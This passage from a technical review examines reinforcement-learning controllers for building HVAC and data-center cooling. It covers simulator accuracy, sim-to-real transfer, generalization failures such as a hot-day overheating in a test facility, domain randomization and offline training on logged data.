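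They had assumed that the random seed would matter little after long training, that a small error in the training data would do no harm, and that equipment would reach its setpoints. They tested the first two assumptions by running pairs of controllers in shadow mode, in which the controllers computed setpoints from live data while the normal control sequence ran the equipment. They tested the third by letting the controller run the building, once with the real battery and once with a simulated battery that followed every command exactly. The table shows the average difference between the setpoints in each pair.

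| What differed | Supply air temperature | Airflow | Battery power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 4.28 °C | 0.060 kg/s | 163 W |
| Fan power in the training data | 3.87 °C | 0.082 kg/s | 189 W |
| Ideal or real battery | 0.72 °C | 0.005 kg/s | 170 W |

The fan accounted for only about 8.5% of the building's load, yet wrong fan figures changed the temperature setpoint by almost 4 °C, and the controller trained on them kept the airflow at its minimum all day. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the uncalibrated data had the largest effect. But changing only the random seed moved the temperature setpoint even more, so one pair of controllers per test is too few to separate the effect of bad data from random variation between training runs.

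The extra cost was clearest in the battery test, where the same controller spent more than twice as much on energy over 24 hours with the real battery as with the ideal one. The tariff probably explains much of this. Electricity cost $1.33 per kWh from 4 to 9 pm and $0.13 at other times, so any energy the battery failed to deliver during those hours had to be bought at about ten times the off-peak price. The test covered one day and used a battery, not a chiller, so it does not show that energy costs generally double with cooling controllers.

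The group also found that the air handler's supply temperature lagged behind its setpoint and often differed from it. Engineers can detect this by logging both the setpoint and the actual temperature. The paper suggests building this behavior into the training simulator and adjusting the reward and state estimates to match. It also warns about sensor placement but reports no test of it.

### Types of simulator and their usual errors

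EnergyPlus and Modelica are the most widely used simulators for this work, according to *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*. EnergyPlus, developed by the US Department of Energy, calculates heat flows through a building's walls, windows and air, and represents most equipment with performance curves. It needs a detailed description of the building. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026), which presents the competition described earlier, criticizes EnergyPlus as hard to configure and to scale to many buildings.

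Under ASHRAE's Guideline 14, a common standard, a model counts as calibrated if its root-mean-square error is at most 30% of average hourly energy use and its overall bias is at most 10%. With monthly data, the limits are 15% and 5%. A model can meet these limits and still simulate a room that warms up too quickly, because they apply to energy use, not to how quickly a room responds.

Modelica is a language for describing physical components with equations. Engineers connect models of pumps, valves, pipes and heat exchangers, and a solver computes how they interact over time. The combined model can therefore include the delays and interacting loops that a performance curve omits. The same guideline applies to these models, though models of well-instrumented water loops can do much better, with errors of 2 to 3%.

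Resistance–capacitance (RC) models extend the single heat store of the first section to a few connected stores, such as air, walls and a concrete ceiling. Typical prediction errors range from about half a degree to more than two degrees. They depend partly on the test, because a week of random fan speeds is much harder to predict than a week under the building's usual controller.

Neural networks and other data-driven models need no description of the building and run fast. They are accurate near the conditions in their training data but can be very wrong elsewhere, with errors above 20 °C in one study. One remedy is a physically consistent network, whose structure prevents it from predicting, for example, that more heating makes a room colder.

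Hybrid simulators are meant to reduce setup work. The simulator in *A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control* (2023) takes floor plans and a list of equipment as input. One technician configured a model of a two-story, 6,300 m² building with 127 HVAC devices in under three hours. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) calibrates such a model against the building's records. The 2023 paper measures how closely the simulator matches the building by starting it from a recorded state, replaying the recorded control actions in five-minute steps and comparing the results with the building's records.

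Replaying the old controller's actions tests the simulator only on those actions. A new policy is useful because it acts differently, and it may take actions for which nobody has checked the simulator.

### Why a small prediction error is not enough

In *Investigations on the Influence of Model Accuracy in Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Guo, Fu and colleagues at Texas A&M University showed how this goes wrong. The group, separate from the one that compared DQN with DDPG, used a detailed Modelica model of a 48 m² building in Chicago as a stand-in for a real one. They fitted three simpler models to its data: an RC model, a neural network and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. They then trained a variant of DQN in each simpler model to choose among 50 fan speeds.

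The first LightGBM model had an error of only 0.94 °C on a test day. But it underestimated room temperatures at low fan speeds, so the policy turned the fan down. The virtual building grew very warm while the model still predicted a temperature below the limit.

A model can have a small average error without learning how the fan affects temperature. If a thermostat keeps a room near 24 °C throughout the training data, a model that always predicts 24 °C is nearly perfect on that data, but a policy trained on that model would learn that the fan has no effect. Guo and colleagues therefore extended the training data from one month to three, including a month with the cooling off, a month of regular fan-speed sweeps and a month of random speeds.

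They then tested each model on new random speeds. The RC model was off by 2.2 °C on average and 5.7 °C at worst. LightGBM was off by only 1.6 °C on average but 14.7 °C at worst, and the neural network by 2.6 °C on average and 25.4 °C at worst. They trained policies on each model with six random seeds and ran the policies in the virtual building for a summer week.

| Trained in | Energy cost | Discomfort (K h) | Final reward, best seed | Average reward, six seeds |
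|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based controller (no training) | $7.16 | 2.0 | −747 | −747 |
| The virtual building itself | $5.27 | 12.0 | −564 | −557 |
| RC model | $5.98 | 8.9 | −692 | −754 |
| LightGBM | $5.63 | 12.3 | −640 | −1,747 |
| Neural network | $5.65 | 12.1 | −662 | −1,378 |

With the best seed, all three simple models produced a policy that beat the rule-based controller by 7 to 14%, but none beat it on average across all six seeds and the tests run during training. On average, the policies from the RC model were about 1% worse than the rules, while those from the two data-driven models scored roughly twice as badly. An engineer without a detailed virtual building to test on could not tell which seed was best.

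A training simulator's worst error over the whole range of actions therefore seems to matter more than its average error. The study probably understates the problem, because the virtual building's chiller has a fixed efficiency and a simple formula reproduced its power use to within 2%. Modeling a real chiller would add more errors.

Engineers can run a similar check on site before training. On a mild day, while the building is empty, they can step the fan or valve through several positions and compare the temperature change with what the simulator predicts.

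### How much accuracy temperature control needs

In *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard of Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory tested a task that tolerates more error. They built four EnergyPlus models of one residential test house, varying the insulation and air leakage so that the heat-loss coefficients were roughly 30% apart. They trained a deep Q-learning agent on each model, then ran the agents in simulation and in the real house.

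All four agents kept the temperature within 1 °C of the setpoint in both settings, although they had learned different control strategies. The real house had more thermal mass than the models assumed, which changed how quickly it responded to heating but did not impair temperature control. Reasonable assumptions about a building's construction may therefore be enough for basic temperature control.

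The account gives no energy savings for any agent, so it does not show that savings persist with a 30% error. Two policies can hold the same temperature with quite different energy use or costs, as the preheating example above shows. Kerr and Howard note that accuracy may matter more for shifting energy use to cheaper hours or responding to requests from the grid.

Their earlier simulation study, *Evaluating Reduced Order Models for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, shows the limits of this tolerance. They trained agents on four RC models of a commercial building in New York State and tested them for a week on a detailed model. The most complete RC model had separate elements for the external walls, roof, floor and internal walls. Its agent followed the occupancy schedule, though in a wider temperature band than intended. The models without the roof or floor elements represented thermal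 mass badly, and their agents left the building consistently too hot or too cold.

The two studies are compatible. In the first, the models had the right structure but somewhat inaccurate parameter values, and feedback from the thermometer corrected for the errors. In the second, simplifying the model removed heat stores that determine how the building responds over several hours.

### An installation in a Swiss office

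Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, transferred a SAC policy from an RC model to an occupied 23 m² office in Dübendorf, Switzerland. Cold water in the concrete ceiling cools the office (a thermally activated building system). Every five minutes, the policy set the opening of the water valve to keep the office between 22 and 24 °C from 7 am to 9 pm, Monday to Saturday, while using little cooling energy.

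The group fitted four RC models to two weeks of summer data and tested them on another week. The largest model, with separate heat stores for the air, walls and ceiling, had the lowest error on the first two weeks, at 0.30 °C. A model with heat stores for only the air and ceiling did better on the test week, at 0.59 °C against 0.62 °C, so the group used that one. None of the models reproduced the late-afternoon temperature peaks, which probably came from lights and appliances that no sensor measured.

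The researchers trained 30 agents with different hyperparameters, each on 30 simulated summers, and chose the one with the best balance of energy use and comfort. The policy received the room's current temperature and its temperatures 15 and 30 minutes earlier, which together show how fast the room is warming or cooling. It also received outdoor temperature forecasts for the next six hours. Because the real valve has little effect at small openings, the software closed it whenever the policy's output was below 10%.

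The plant changed during the trial. The first policy ran from July 1 to 19, 2023, with about 600 W of cooling power. The operators then lowered the water temperature from 19 to 18 °C, which raised the cooling power to about 750 W. The group trained a new policy for the stronger system and ran it from July 23 to August 21. They did not test the old policy on the stronger system, so the trial does not show how much the retraining mattered.

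The rule-based baseline ran from June 24 to 29 and included cooling before occupants arrived. The learned controllers had 68% fewer temperature violations than this baseline and used the same cooling energy on average. The first policy's cooling rate was 9% below the baseline, while the second policy's was above it.

In simulation, the policy used 15% less energy than the same rules and cut violations by at most 26%. In the office, the comfort gain was much larger, but the energy saving disappeared. The simulator correctly predicted that the policy would beat the rules, but it got the sizes of the energy and comfort gains wrong.

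The baseline is also weak because it lasted at most six days. To correct for weather, Silvestri and colleagues multiplied each day's figures by the ratio of the average outdoor temperature to that day's, and by the same ratio for sunshine. A day with half the average sunshine therefore counts double, although neither cooling needs nor discomfort scale so simply. They also left out days when the controller lost its connection for 2.5 hours or more, because the office's default controller took over during the outages.

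Feedback let the policy correct for some effects that the simulator left out. On August 16, someone opened the door to a cooler adjacent room, the office temperature dropped sharply, and the policy closed the valve. But feedback could not make up for a lack of cooling power. On hot afternoons, the office temperature rose about half a degree above the limit with the valve almost fully open.

### Digital twins of data centers

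A digital twin is a detailed simulation that engineers tie to measurements from one particular plant. In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) built one in Modelica for Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that runs at 8 to 30 MW. Liquid carries heat from Frontier's processors to water loops and then to cooling towers. They checked the model against 47,186 ten-minute records from 2023, which cover about 90% of the year. The model's errors in the three active water loops were between 2.0 and 2.7%.

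That check is easier to pass than it sounds, because the model receives the measured heat load, flow and supply temperature as inputs, and these nearly determine the return water temperature through conservation of energy. The pumps also ran at fixed speeds that gave about 200 kg/s in winter and 350 to 400 kg/s in summer, so the records cover few other operating patterns. Jadhav and Liu found that the system ran at 2.9 times the minimum safe flow. If that ratio held in winter, a controller running at the minimum would use about 70 kg/s, which is below the plant's lowest normal flow of 113 kg/s.

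The twin also idealizes equipment. Its heat exchangers transfer a fixed share of the possible heat, and its towers always cool water to 4 °C above the wet-bulb temperature. In the model, the best combination of flow and water temperature cut cooling energy use by 30.1%. When the authors limited how fast equipment could change its settings, the saving fell only slightly, to 27.8%.

They consider it an advantage that the optimizer and the test use the same equations, because this removes any gap between two models. It does not reduce the gap between the model and the supercomputer, and they did not run the strategy on the real plant.

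A twin can also include parts that its operators have not measured. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) extended an earlier Oak Ridge twin of Frontier into a training environment for reinforcement learning, adding valves that divide the coolant among about 10,000 groups of servers. The original twin's agreement with the plant's records is not evidence that these additions behave realistically.

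Air-cooled rooms are harder to model than water loops. Pipes confine water, so a flow meter and two thermometers are enough to calculate the heat it carries. Air leaks around and over the racks, and nobody normally measures how much passes through each one. If the air entering a rack is 10% exhaust at 40 °C and 90% supply air at 20 °C, its temperature is 22 °C. At the top of the rack, where the exhaust share might be 35%, the temperature reaches 27 °C, the upper end of ASHRAE's recommended range. A model therefore has to predict the exhaust share accurately for each rack.

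Computational fluid dynamics can calculate these flows by dividing the room into a fine grid and solving the equations of motion for the air. But the airflow changes when server fans speed up, or when someone moves a rack or removes a blanking panel, and recalculating it is slow. If one solution took an hour, a million training steps would take 114 years. Engineers therefore usually train on faster approximations, fitted to a limited set of calculations or sensor readings.

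### Training on many simulated buildings

No simulator is exact, so engineers can train one policy on many versions of the simulator, a method called domain randomization. At the start of each episode, the program draws new values for uncertain parameters such as wall insulation, thermal mass or heat pump efficiency. The policy must earn a good average reward across these versions, so it cannot depend on one exact value for any parameter.

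The policy usually does not receive the drawn values, so past measurements are important. Suppose the house from the start of this section might store either 5 or 8 kWh per degree. A single reading of 17 °C cannot distinguish the two versions. After an hour of full heating, the lighter one has warmed by about 1.2 °C and the heavier one by 0.8 °C, so a policy that sees the last hour's data can tell them apart and adjust. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that, under mild conditions, a policy can transfer without any training data from the real system. They also highlighted the importance of policies that use their history. Yet most building studies, as the first section noted, give the controller no past states.

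Without that memory, the policy has to compromise between the two houses. The lighter house needs 3.2 hours to warm up and the heavier one about 5.2. A policy that always starts heating 5.2 hours ahead wastes heat in the lighter house, and one that starts later leaves the heavier house cold. The wider the range of simulated buildings, the more performance a policy loses in the one building where it will run.

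*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) resamples 25 simulator parameters in each episode. It notes that if the range is too narrow, the policy fits only a few buildings, and if it is too wide, training becomes unstable. To address this, a second network learns which realistic parameter combinations are most useful for training, and those are sampled more often. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) notes that when environments are selected this way, the training buildings may drift too far from those the policy will control.

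The method also takes computing time. According to the 2023 paper, Sinergym, the collection of simulated buildings, takes about three seconds to load a new weather pattern. With day-long episodes and 15-minute steps, the 1.2 million training steps used in the Brussels study would require 12,500 resets, adding more than ten hours to each training run.

There is little field evidence for the method in HVAC. The closest case Silvestri and colleagues describe is DeepValve, a controller that another group trained on simplified models of twenty buildings and then used to run a floor and ceiling heating system in an occupied Swiss test building, with a reported energy saving of 44%. Silvestri and colleagues point out that the study had no way to compare the controller fairly with its baseline in the real building. It also had no version trained on a single building, which would be needed to attribute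 the saving to training on varied buildings.

Randomization covers only what the simulator can vary. If every simulated valve responds instantly, varying wall thickness will not prepare a policy for a valve that sticks. Engineers can also randomize delays, sensor offsets, missed setpoints and ignored commands, and can use plant logs of requested and achieved values to choose realistic ranges.

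## Weather, workloads and buildings outside the training data

Even in an accurate simulator, a policy learns only about the conditions that engineers simulate. Training maximizes average reward, which rare conditions hardly affect. If heat strains a plant for ten hours a year, those hours make up 40 of the year's 35,040 quarter-hour steps, or about 0.1% of the data. A policy that handles them badly can still get nearly the best possible average reward.

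A DQN estimates a value for every action in any state, and nothing in its output distinguishes states that training never visited. Suppose that between 15 and 25 °C outdoors, chilled water at 10 °C uses less energy than water at 6.7 °C and cools the room equally well. The network learns to assign the warmer water a higher value and will probably do the same at 35 °C. The real plant may have a threshold, say at 29 °C, above which the warmer water can't remove heat fast enough, but data from milder days would not show it. A PI loop avoids this problem because it keeps opening the valve while the room is too warm, whatever the weather.

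A combination of measurements can also be rare or absent in the training data even when each measurement is common on its own. A policy that trains well keeps the room cool on hot days, so its training data contain few hours with both 32 °C outdoors and 25 °C indoors. If a real room overheats, the policy has had little training in how to cool it down.

### The hot days at FLEXLAB

The best-documented failure of this kind happened at FLEXLAB, the Berkeley test facility where Prakash's group had run its battery tests. Guo and colleagues set up a 60 m² test cell as an office with six cubicles. Mannequins, equipment and lights gave off up to 2,050 W of heat on a typical office schedule, and the team injected as much carbon dioxide as six people would exhale. An air-cooled chiller supplied cold water to an air handler.

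The group first planned to let DQN choose the fan speed, the outdoor air damper opening and the chilled-water temperature. The combinations made training too difficult, so they fixed the fan at 30% during occupied hours (6 am to 10 pm) and left DQN four actions. Every 15 minutes it chose a damper opening of 20% or 100% and a chilled-water setpoint of 6.7 or 10 °C. The rule-based baseline used the same fan speed and 22 °C room setpoint, but kept the damper at 20% and the water at 6.7 °C while the office was occupied.

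They trained DQN in a simulator calibrated on measurements from July and August 2023. The training weather was four days selected to cover a wide range of temperatures, which contain only 384 quarter-hours, however many times training repeats them.

Between August and October 2023, the baseline ran for 22 days and DQN for nine. On mild days, with an average outdoor temperature below 24 °C, DQN kept the damper fully open for most of the day to cool the office with outdoor air. It also raised the water setpoint to 10 °C, which made the chiller more efficient. The group fitted a line to each controller's daily energy use against outdoor temperature and estimated that DQN used 16.8% less energy than the baseline. The extra outdoor air also lowered the carbon dioxide level.

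The saving is real, but part of it comes from comparison with a weak baseline. A simple rule that opens the damper whenever the outdoor air is cool enough would have achieved some of it without learning.

On the hot day the paper describes in detail, DQN started the same way, using outdoor air and warmer chilled water from 6 to 10 am. As the day heated up, the damper went back to its minimum, but DQN left the water at the higher setpoint. The water was too warm to meet the cooling load, and the room overheated. After an hour, a separate safety rule lowered the setpoint. Guo and colleagues call this a control failure. On hot days, DQN also saved almost no energy compared with the baseline.

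The failure must have come from errors in the network's estimates, because the comfort weight was high enough to make colder water clearly the right choice. The reward subtracted 2.5 for each degree above 22.5 °C in every step, while the whole system rarely used more than 0.25 kWh in a step. Being a tenth of a degree too warm therefore lowered the reward as much as running everything at full power.

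The paper offers three possible explanations:

- **Too little hot weather in training.** Berkeley is usually hottest in September and October. The training days included similar or slightly cooler weather, but perhaps not enough of it for DQN to try all its actions in the heat.
- **A state that the simulator rarely produced.** Once the room is too warm, the air returning to the cooling coil is warmer too, so the coil has more work to do and the supply air misses its setpoint. With 20% outdoor air at 32 °C, the coil has to cool the mixture by 11.2 °C when the room is at 22 °C and by 13.6 °C when it is at 25 °C. That is 21% more cooling at the moment when the plant is already falling short.
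- **Poor training.** As noted earlier, training did not converge consistently even with four actions.

The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but an engineer with the logs could find out. If the simulator, given the hot day's measurements, predicts that 10 °C water keeps the room cool, the simulator is wrong. If it correctly predicts overheating and the policy still chooses the warmer water, the fault lies in the training. Running several policies trained with different seeds on the same measurements would show whether this one had an unlucky seed. The simulator seems the more likely cause, since the group fitted it before Berkeley's usual hot season.

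The trial also had only three hot days, two under DQN and one under the baseline. That is enough to show that the failure can happen in a real building, but too little data to estimate how often it does.

### Policies in a climate they were not trained in

Simulation allows far more tests than a field trial. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) was an early systematic simulation study. It trained PPO, SAC and TD3 (a more stable relative of DDPG) on a five-zone office and a two-zone data center simulated in Sinergym, with weather from Arizona, New York and Washington. Each training run lasted 20 simulated years, with random variations added to the weather.

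In the office, none of the learned controllers beat the rule-based one, even in the climate they were trained in. In the data center, TD3 earned a higher reward than the rule-based controller in all three climates, mainly by letting room temperatures get close to their upper limit. In the hot climate, temperatures exceeded that limit by less than 0.7 °C.

The study then ran each SAC office policy in the other two climates. The table shows the average reward, where values closer to zero are better.

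| Tested in | Trained in Washington (cool) | Trained in New York (mixed) | Trained in Arizona (hot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | −0.226 | −0.251 | −0.258 |
| New York | −0.361 | −0.344 | −0.366 |
| Arizona | −0.482 | −0.460 | −0.454 |

The policy trained in the local climate always did best, and the others did 1 to 14% worse. These losses are averages over a whole year, so they can hide very poor control on a few afternoons. The study also trained with a single random seed, so a second run might rank the policies differently.

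SAC also struggled when the allowed temperature band changed, even within the training climate. The office's band was 23 to 26 °C from June to September and 20 to 23.5 °C for the rest of the year. In New York weather, SAC adapted poorly to the summer band and let the office fall up to 2.4 °C below it. The band changes only twice a year, so 20 simulated years contain 40 changes.

Manjavacas and colleagues later varied the building instead of the weather, running their heat pump controller in simulated houses with degraded building properties absent from its training. Temperatures typically strayed only about 0.1 °C outside the comfort band, but energy use rose in every degraded house. A leakier house needs more heat under any controller, so finding how much of the increase was avoidable would require comparing the controller with a policy trained for that house.

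### Thousands of simulated buildings

Taboga and colleagues built their Building2Building benchmark (2026) to test how well policies generalize across buildings. It contains 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 of each of six types, and 90% of them are for training. The houses follow the statistics of Québec's housing stock. The commercial buildings start from standard reference designs in 16 North American locations, and a generator varies their size, window area, insulation and air leakage.

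The main experiment used single-family houses with a constant target temperature, over 90 winter days and with no energy term in the reward. The group trained three kinds of PPO policy for four million steps each and tested them on 100 houses:

- a specialist for each test house, trained only on that house
- a general policy that got a new training house in every episode
- a general policy that also received five facts about the house, including its floor area and year of construction

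The specialist policies did best by a wide margin, and the general policy with the five facts did better than the one without them. All three kept most houses near the target, but both general policies failed badly in a few of the 100 houses, while the specialists performed consistently. Those few failures matter more than the median result for a company that wants to install one policy in many homes.

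Some of the gap may come from limited training. A 90-day episode has 25,920 five-minute steps, so if four million steps is the total for a run, a general policy trained on only about 155 winters, and on at most 155 of the 900 training houses. The five facts also describe the house indirectly. The year of construction is a rough guide to insulation, but no input gives the heat loss or the heat stored per degree. The networks had no memory, so they could not infer these properties from the house's response over the previous hours.

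The group also trained a single policy on retail stores, fast-food restaurants, small offices and medium offices, again with a reward that left out energy use. These buildings have different numbers of sensors and actuators, so the policy used a transformer, a network that can process a variable number of inputs. It beat the conventional controller in some of the 20 unseen buildings.

*Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* compared a policy trained on randomized zones with one trained on a single fixed zone. Both had memory, and the score, where lower is better, combined energy cost, discomfort and a penalty for running equipment at its limits. The randomized policy scored 8.7% higher than the other policy on the fixed zone, but 51.4% lower on a different zone. On that second zone, it scored 46.6% higher than an MPC with an exact model of the zone. An owner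 who is sure about the building's properties would choose the policy trained on the fixed zone, but few owners are sure. The paper tested only one shifted zone, in simulation, after a short preliminary training run, so the exact figures will change.

### Data centers that change after installation

A data center's heat load can change within minutes, its equipment within months, and its temperature limits whenever a customer signs a new agreement, while an office may keep the same walls and equipment for twenty years.

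AI training jobs make thousands of processors start and stop together, so the heat load swings sharply. If a hall with 2,000 m³ of air suddenly received 200 kW more heat than the cooling removed, the air would warm by 1 °C every 12 seconds if nothing else absorbed the heat. The metal and the building absorb some of it, but a policy that acts every 15 minutes still depends on faster, lower-level control loops. According to Ullah and colleagues, simplified assumptions about load or occupancy are known to inflate simulated performance, and controllers have been observed to degrade in the field as conditions drift.

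Li and colleagues cite a projection that AI training will raise average rack power from 8 to 30 kW by 2027. A policy trained on the old load never had to supply the airflow that the new racks require. Planned changes are risky under any kind of control. In October 2023, a chilled-water system misconfigured during an upgrade at an Equinix data center in Singapore caused overheating and disrupted bank services, although no learned controller was involved.

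If a customer's agreed temperature limit drops from 27 to 25 °C, a policy that doesn't receive the limit as an input will keep running the room at 26.5 °C. Someone has to retrain the policy, unless its designer included the limit as an input and varied it during training.

In liquid cooling, water carries heat directly from the processors. The system has different sensors and valves from an air-cooled room, so a policy trained for air cooling can't be connected to it. A policy can more easily handle a change in the size of a liquid-cooled system. Naug and colleagues trained a policy on a simulated plant with two cooling towers and five server cabinets, then ran it on larger plants. It kept server temperatures within the ideal range, while the rule-based controller overcooled idle groups of servers and let others leave the range. The larger plants are probably made of more copies of similar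 simulated parts, so this tests a change in size but not unfamiliar equipment.

*Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) adds that the relation between cooling and power changes with the workload mix, the equipment and the weather. It recommends continuously updating models of this relation with operating data.

### A new policy for each condition

DCoPilot, which Li and colleagues published in February 2026, is designed to produce a policy for a new server load or temperature limit without retraining.

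The group tested DCoPilot over 40 simulated days in an air-cooled server room. The temperature limit changed on day 14 and the number of servers on day 28. DCoPilot kept the average violation below 0.1 °C throughout. A policy that needed retraining after each change had violations of up to 4 °C during ten days of retraining.

That alternative is weaker than it needed to be, because it learned while controlling the room. In the paper, training policies for eight different conditions in the simulator took about eight minutes. Operators know in advance when they will install servers or sign a new agreement, so they could train a replacement policy before the change. DCoPilot's advantage would be larger for unplanned changes.

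A single policy that took the server count and temperature limit as extra inputs did worse than DCoPilot. On combinations of the two that fell between the training conditions, its average temperature error was 1.22 °C, against 0.31 °C for DCoPilot. According to the paper, this is because even a small change in conditions can sharply change the best action, and an ordinary network smooths over such changes.

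In another comparison in the paper, a language model chose the control actions directly, guided by past operating examples. When only the temperature limit varied, from 22 to 27 °C, its average error was 0.33 °C, slightly better than DCoPilot's 0.43 °C. When the number of servers varied from 100 to 150, its average error was 7.24 °C, and with 140 or more servers it always violated the limit. Its examples contained nothing similar to the larger loads. Tests that varied only the temperature limit would have missed this failure.

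The PID code written by a language model, which came close to DCoPilot in the earlier comparison, also matched DCoPilot's average errors in both of these tests (0.43 and 0.38 °C).

All of these results come from simulation, using models of the room fitted to operating data. DCoPilot also covers only conditions within its training range and changes that leave the equipment the same. A new cooling unit or a different room layout would require starting again. Li and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that the method offers no worst-case guarantee.

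### What reduces the risk

The simplest way to prepare a controller for unfamiliar weather is to train it on weather from several years and climates, in random order. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* reports that Biemann's group made its data-center policies more robust by training them on different weather files. *Counter-Dyna* (2026) reports that its method, which trains partly on a learned building model, generalized well to an unseen weather regime in BOPTEST simulations.

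The 2024 Sinergym study also trained SAC on its three climates one after another, from cool to hot. The resulting policy mostly did worse than the policies trained on one climate, and it came closest to them in Arizona, the last climate in the sequence. With the order reversed, the policy did well in Washington and worse elsewhere. The network had overwritten what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

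Engineers can deliberately train the policy on more extreme days than random sampling would provide. If four days in a year are very hot, 500 training days drawn at random will include only about five or six of them. Reserving a quarter of the episodes for hot days raises the number to 125. The policy receives the outdoor temperature, so it can still behave differently in mild weather. Engineers can also start some episodes with an overheated room, so that the policy learns to recover, or add a few degrees to recorded weather to create a heat wave. These methods help only if the simulator correctly reproduces the limits of the chiller and cooling coil in hot weather. Otherwise, the extra hot days train the policy for equipment that behaves differently from the real chiller and coil.

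The FLEXLAB experiment comes closest to a field test of this measure. The group chose training days that covered a range of temperatures, but the policy still failed in hot weather. A proper test would run two policies in the same building, one trained with extra hot days and one without.

**Retraining by season.** Here too, the main danger is that the policy forgets what it learned in other seasons, so the training set should keep data from every season. Each retraining also produces a new policy whose performance depends partly on the random seed, so someone has to validate it before it controls anything.

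Models fitted to one season can be very wrong in another. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, fitted models to summer data from a simulated seven-zone office in Hebei, China, and tested them on winter data, then did the reverse. The table shows the error in predicted room temperature as a percentage of the average value.

| Model | Summer to winter | Winter to summer |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model with heat-balance penalty | 11.6% | 6.8% |
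| Diffusion model without the penalty | 16.1% | 9.6% |
| MambaFormer | 43.2% | 34.0% |
| Variational autoencoder | 45.0% | 38.2% |

The diffusion model generates a forecast by removing noise step by step, and the other two models are different kinds of neural network. The penalty discourages forecasts that violate a heat balance like the one in the first section. The paper attributes the good transfer to this penalty, which cut the error by more than a quarter, but the diffusion model had most of its advantage over the other two networks even without the penalty.

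Field teams have retrained controllers after a change in the plant. Silvestri's group did so in the Swiss office but did not measure the benefit of retraining.

Policies that are given facts about the building, or generated from them, have worked in simulations by Taboga and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, but neither group tested them on a real plant. The facts must be correct. If the inventory lists 100 servers and the room holds 130, the system will produce a policy suited to 100. A policy that uses a memory of recent measurements instead doesn't depend on such records. DeepValve, described earlier, used varied training and ran in an occupied building, but without the comparison needed to show that the varied training helped.

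The plant's software can compare each new set of measurements with the training data and switch to a conventional controller if it finds nothing similar. Checking each sensor against its training range is easy but misses new combinations of familiar values. At FLEXLAB, the outdoor temperature might have passed such a check, because the training days included weather almost as hot. Measuring the distance to the nearest training states would be more likely to flag a hot afternoon with an overheated room and 10 °C water, because the simulator rarely produced that combination.

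## Training on logged data and adapting on site

Training on data from the plant avoids simulator error. Most building management systems already record temperatures, setpoints and power every few minutes, and these records show how the real equipment responded. Engineers can train a policy on the old controller's logs alone (offline reinforcement learning) or let a policy keep learning after installation. Luo's team did both in its chiller plants.

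### Why untried actions look good

If the team at FLEXLAB had trained on its baseline's logs instead of a simulator, the logs would have contained no occupied hour with 10 °C water, because the baseline kept the chilled water at 6.7 °C whenever the office was occupied. A neural network would still output a value for 10 °C water in those hours, but there would be no data to check it against.

Training makes such guesses worse. The critic moves each estimate toward the target

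r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the new policy would take there. The policy searches for the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions that the critic overrates. In a simulator, it would then try the action, earn a poor reward and correct the estimate. With logs alone, the error stays in the target and spreads to earlier states. Researchers call this extrapolation error.

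An older way to use logs is to fit a model of the plant to them and train the policy in that model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) did this because trial and error on the real plant could overheat the servers and shut them down. But cooling valves open when rooms are hot, so open valves and hot rooms occur together in the logs, and a model fitted to them can wrongly predict that opening a valve heats the room.

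The first version of the hotel controller in *From Data to Valves* predicted the effect of a valve position from the seven most similar moments in the logs. On 26 of 45 units, the model predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. The group dropped the model and now trains directly on recorded steps. These show what followed each action, but only for actions that the controller in use at the time chose.

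### Penalizing or excluding unfamiliar actions

The usual remedy keeps the new policy close to the old controller. In its general form, training maximizes Q(s, π(s)) subject to

D(π, π_b) ≤ ε

where π_b is the old controller's behavior, D measures how far the new policy departs from it, and ε is the allowed distance. A simpler method, TD3+BC, adds a penalty to the TD3 algorithm instead of a limit. For each logged state s and logged action a, it maximizes

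λ·Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here λ is a constant α divided by the average size of the Q values. Suppose that average is 100, the logged fan speed was 70%, and the critic estimates that each 10-point cut in speed adds 0.8 to the Q value. With actions on a scale from 0 to 1, the best compromise is a fan speed of 60% if α is 2.5 and 30% if α is 10. Raising α therefore makes the new controller rely more on the critic and copy the old controller less.

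Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the critic instead. It adds this term to the critic's training error:

c · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions)

Minimizing this term lowers the estimates for actions that the policy prefers and raises them for actions in the logs. The constant c sets the strength of this effect. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) excludes unfamiliar actions altogether by training the critic only on logged actions.

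### How much data, and how varied

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, measured how the logs affect the result of offline training. They generated the logs by running a SAC controller in simulations of a mixed-use building in Greece and a two-zone data center.

One set of logs recorded all three million steps of SAC's training, including its mistakes. Trained on this varied data, ordinary SAC and TD3 eventually did about as well as three offline algorithms. Another set came from the trained SAC controller, with random noise added on 10% of its steps. SAC and TD3 did much worse on these logs, while the offline algorithms still did well. CQL generally did best.

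Logs of good control sometimes made better training data when they included some noisy steps. The group varied the share of noisy steps and trained CQL on each version. In the data center, the best share was 20% when the noise was small and 5% when it was large. In the mixed-use building, it was between 30 and 50%. The paper's explanation is that an offline learner can combine good parts of different days, which requires some variety in the logs.

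The amount of data mattered less. Cutting the logs from one million steps to 100,000 made no clear difference. At the data center's ten-minute step, 100,000 steps cover a little under two years.

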